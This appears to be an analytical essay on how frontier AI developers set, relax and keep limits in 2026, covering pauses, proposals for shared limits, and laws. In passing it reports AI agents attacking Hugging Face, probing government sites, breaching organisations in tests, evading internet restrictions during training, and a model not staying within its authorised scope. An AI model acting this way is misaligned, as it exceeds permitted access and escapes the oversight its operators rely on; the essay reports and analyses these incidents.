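The majority stated the agency problem unusually clearly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, they held that the question was what Anthropic does, not why. A military that buys a tank can inspect it and keep it as it is, but a buyer of AI depends on a developer that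 can change the product with its next version.

In this case neither side accepted the other's condition, so Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the customer. It could afford to lose the contract, which was worth a sixth of Discovery Loop's first funding round. A start-up with a single large sponsor would have found it much harder to refuse that sponsor's condition.

The designation costs Anthropic more than the contract, because defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department either. Other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering seeking further review. Unless it wins, any developer that wants to restrict how the military uses its AI risks losing contractors' business as well as the department's.

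## Limits that developers set themselves

Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use even though it lost a large customer over them. It was less willing to keep a limit that might make it fall behind its competitors, and in February 2026 it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still held back work several times later that year, mostly after security incidents involving their own models.

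### How a limit works

A developer's limit usually has three parts: a capability threshold, a safeguard the developer must have once a model crosses it, and a rule for what happens if the safeguard is missing. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can break into well-defended computers on its own, the developer will stop training until it can protect the model's weights from theft. Such a promise doesn't restrict the developer until a model gets near the threshold, so developers who think the dangerous abilities are a long way off will find it easiest to make.

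Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these limits "if-then commitments" and compares them to an early version of a product. Companies publish something vague, then revise it as they find problems. He argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so this approach may be the best hope of having something workable in time. But a company that expects to revise its limits gives rivals little assurance that it will keep to them.

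OpenAI sets its limits in its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly.

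OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The release was consistent with the framework because OpenAI itself judged its safeguards adequate. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. The threshold affected how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release.

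The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

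In the race models, a developer that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead, which may be why a developer would want this condition. But the condition makes the limit weakest in a close race. If two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. A developer also can't be sure how large its lead is, because its rivals have unreleased models too.

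### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 sets a more radical limit. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain, Greg Brockman likewise said that OpenAI's goal was for AGI to go well, not to be the one to build it.

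If OpenAI kept the promise, there would be one fewer competitor at the most dangerous stage of the race. But OpenAI has to decide whether the rival is close enough and careful enough, and it would lose its own chance of winning if it decided that the rival was both.

In a close race, the trigger condition might never be met. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years and three developers are equally likely to build it first. If "success" means building it first, each has a one-in-three chance, so none has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, even after METR reported in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

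### What developers held back in 2026

Most public information about the 2026 pauses comes from the developers, mainly from *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On the events of September, the Press Trust of India reported on OpenAI's own account of its pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal story about the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Developer | Trigger | What it held back | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
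|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Internal Astra work without stronger controls, training for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two weeks for deployment training; the largest run waited until 28 August | Meta, xAI and DeepSeek released models |
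| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | The same three released models; OpenAI paused some training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards; no date given | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
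| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's public release | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google another Gemini 4 model |

The Associated Press instead attributed OpenAI's September pause to incidents over the summer in which its agents probed US government sites. The pause was the broadest of the year, but OpenAI's researchers still used more AI in October than in September, presumably using models that the pause did not cover or no longer covered. Brockman also said that after the Hugging Face attack the company had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman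 warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei explains that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, many of them from the teams that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

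Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of an American rival, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. If it were six to twelve months ahead of a Chinese rival, six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter. But delaying one training run by six weeks need not set Anthropic's capabilities back by six weeks, since it can keep improving the models it already has.

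Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month when it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders still can't tell how much work stopped. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, although it is withholding some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

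Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Suppose a developer needs 60 days of research with each new model to produce the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and slow progress by 19%, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 150 days and slow progress by 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

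### Proposals for shared limits

In November 2025, well before it paused anything, OpenAI recommended that frontier developers agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce racing (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other developers also called for shared limits in an open letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that industry and democratic governments manage the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed them.

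Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks both companies have since fallen short of providing full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Limited access would make any agreement to pace development harder to enforce. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was already winning the race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

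On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure where a limit should be. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the *i*th token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and a recent internal model scored about 0.76, where lower is better. The probability a model typically gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a probability of about 50%. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross an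 agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because it also accounts for gains from more efficient methods. But perplexity doesn't measure gains from post-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the growth in METR's time horizons over that period, and developers close to the limit could shift their spending to post-training.

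Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture extended reasoning and that scores are hard to compare across developers, because developers train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Pachocki therefore wants to use other measurements as well.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. Brockman expects this method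 to become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

The post commits OpenAI to very little. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to promise the same. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system meant surrendering control, so the promise does not rule out any particular project. The only step the company has already taken at some sacrifice to itself is publishing its perplexity scores.

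Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Amodei had published his own proposal earlier the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation, which would settle more of these questions:

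| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | Not specified | An agency would set capability thresholds; he gives no values |
| Who checks | Not specified | Government agencies or licensed third parties, with embedded evaluators |
| Penalty | Not specified | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
| Limit on AI that builds AI | None beyond the general thresholds | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to build its successor |

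According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that developers would agree on OpenAI's limits among themselves, while the law would impose Amodei's. The two proposals could work together, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure. But by early December no other developer appeared to have agreed to a specific limit.

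Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, quickly responded to Amodei that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that established companies would write the rules to keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The waiting period might instead help newcomers, because it would mostly bind whoever had just built a much more capable model, and rivals a few months behind could use the time to catch up. But risk assessments and audits cost a small company more relative to its size, so the exemption Amodei wants for companies below the frontier matters a great deal to new entrants.

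Mowshowitz supports the call for independent audits but doubts they would be effective, because a company could satisfy the formal requirements without being candid. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead, but that reason only counts against a pause that doesn't include everyone.

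### Rules that already bind developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary limits enforceable. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. But a developer can still rewrite its framework, and $1 million is little to a company with billions in revenue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promises the law enforces may not be the ones the company is best known for.

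Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A newcomer such as Discovery Loop could therefore train a frontier model without being subject to most of them until its revenue passed that threshold.

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold instead. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risks, and anyone who offers it in the EU has to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. These laws require assessment and disclosure, but none limits the capability of the AI systems a company may build.

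Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but no court can enforce it. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects Trump to clash with the new Democratic Congress because he opposes broad restrictions.

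### Does caution cost the lead?

OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has acknowledged such costs too. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. Rivals did not wait for either company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

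If these limits hurt the developers much, the harm is hard to see from outside. In November, after all of OpenAI's pauses, its newest model and Anthropic's were still among the strongest in the world. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, though that may be because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

The effect of a short pause may be too small to measure. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and a partial pause sets a company back by less than that. Nobody knows how far ahead either company would have been if it had never paused. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much a pause sets them back, since a sacrifice makes them look responsible and strengthens the case for imposing limits on their rivals.

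In Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful model of pacing, developers can accept limits when they all face the same danger. The record of August and September is weak evidence that developers will slow down because others do. OpenAI and Anthropic held back work at about the same time in August, but each had just had an incident of its own and so had reason to fix its security whatever the other did. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg cited that delay while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

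Anthropic's November delay is a better test because the company was not responding to an incident and its rivals had not promised to do the same. It delayed even though its own policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cares only about profit would delay if it thought the danger was very high or expected others to follow. Anthropic may also care about more than profit, or the delay may have set it back little, since it had several finished models it had not yet released.

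Rivals' next moves would help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI or Google postponed a large training run without an incident of its own, that would suggest one developer's restraint makes it easier for others to hold back. If they sped up and Anthropic then started training in January with its security work unfinished, that would suggest competition had made the limit too hard to keep.
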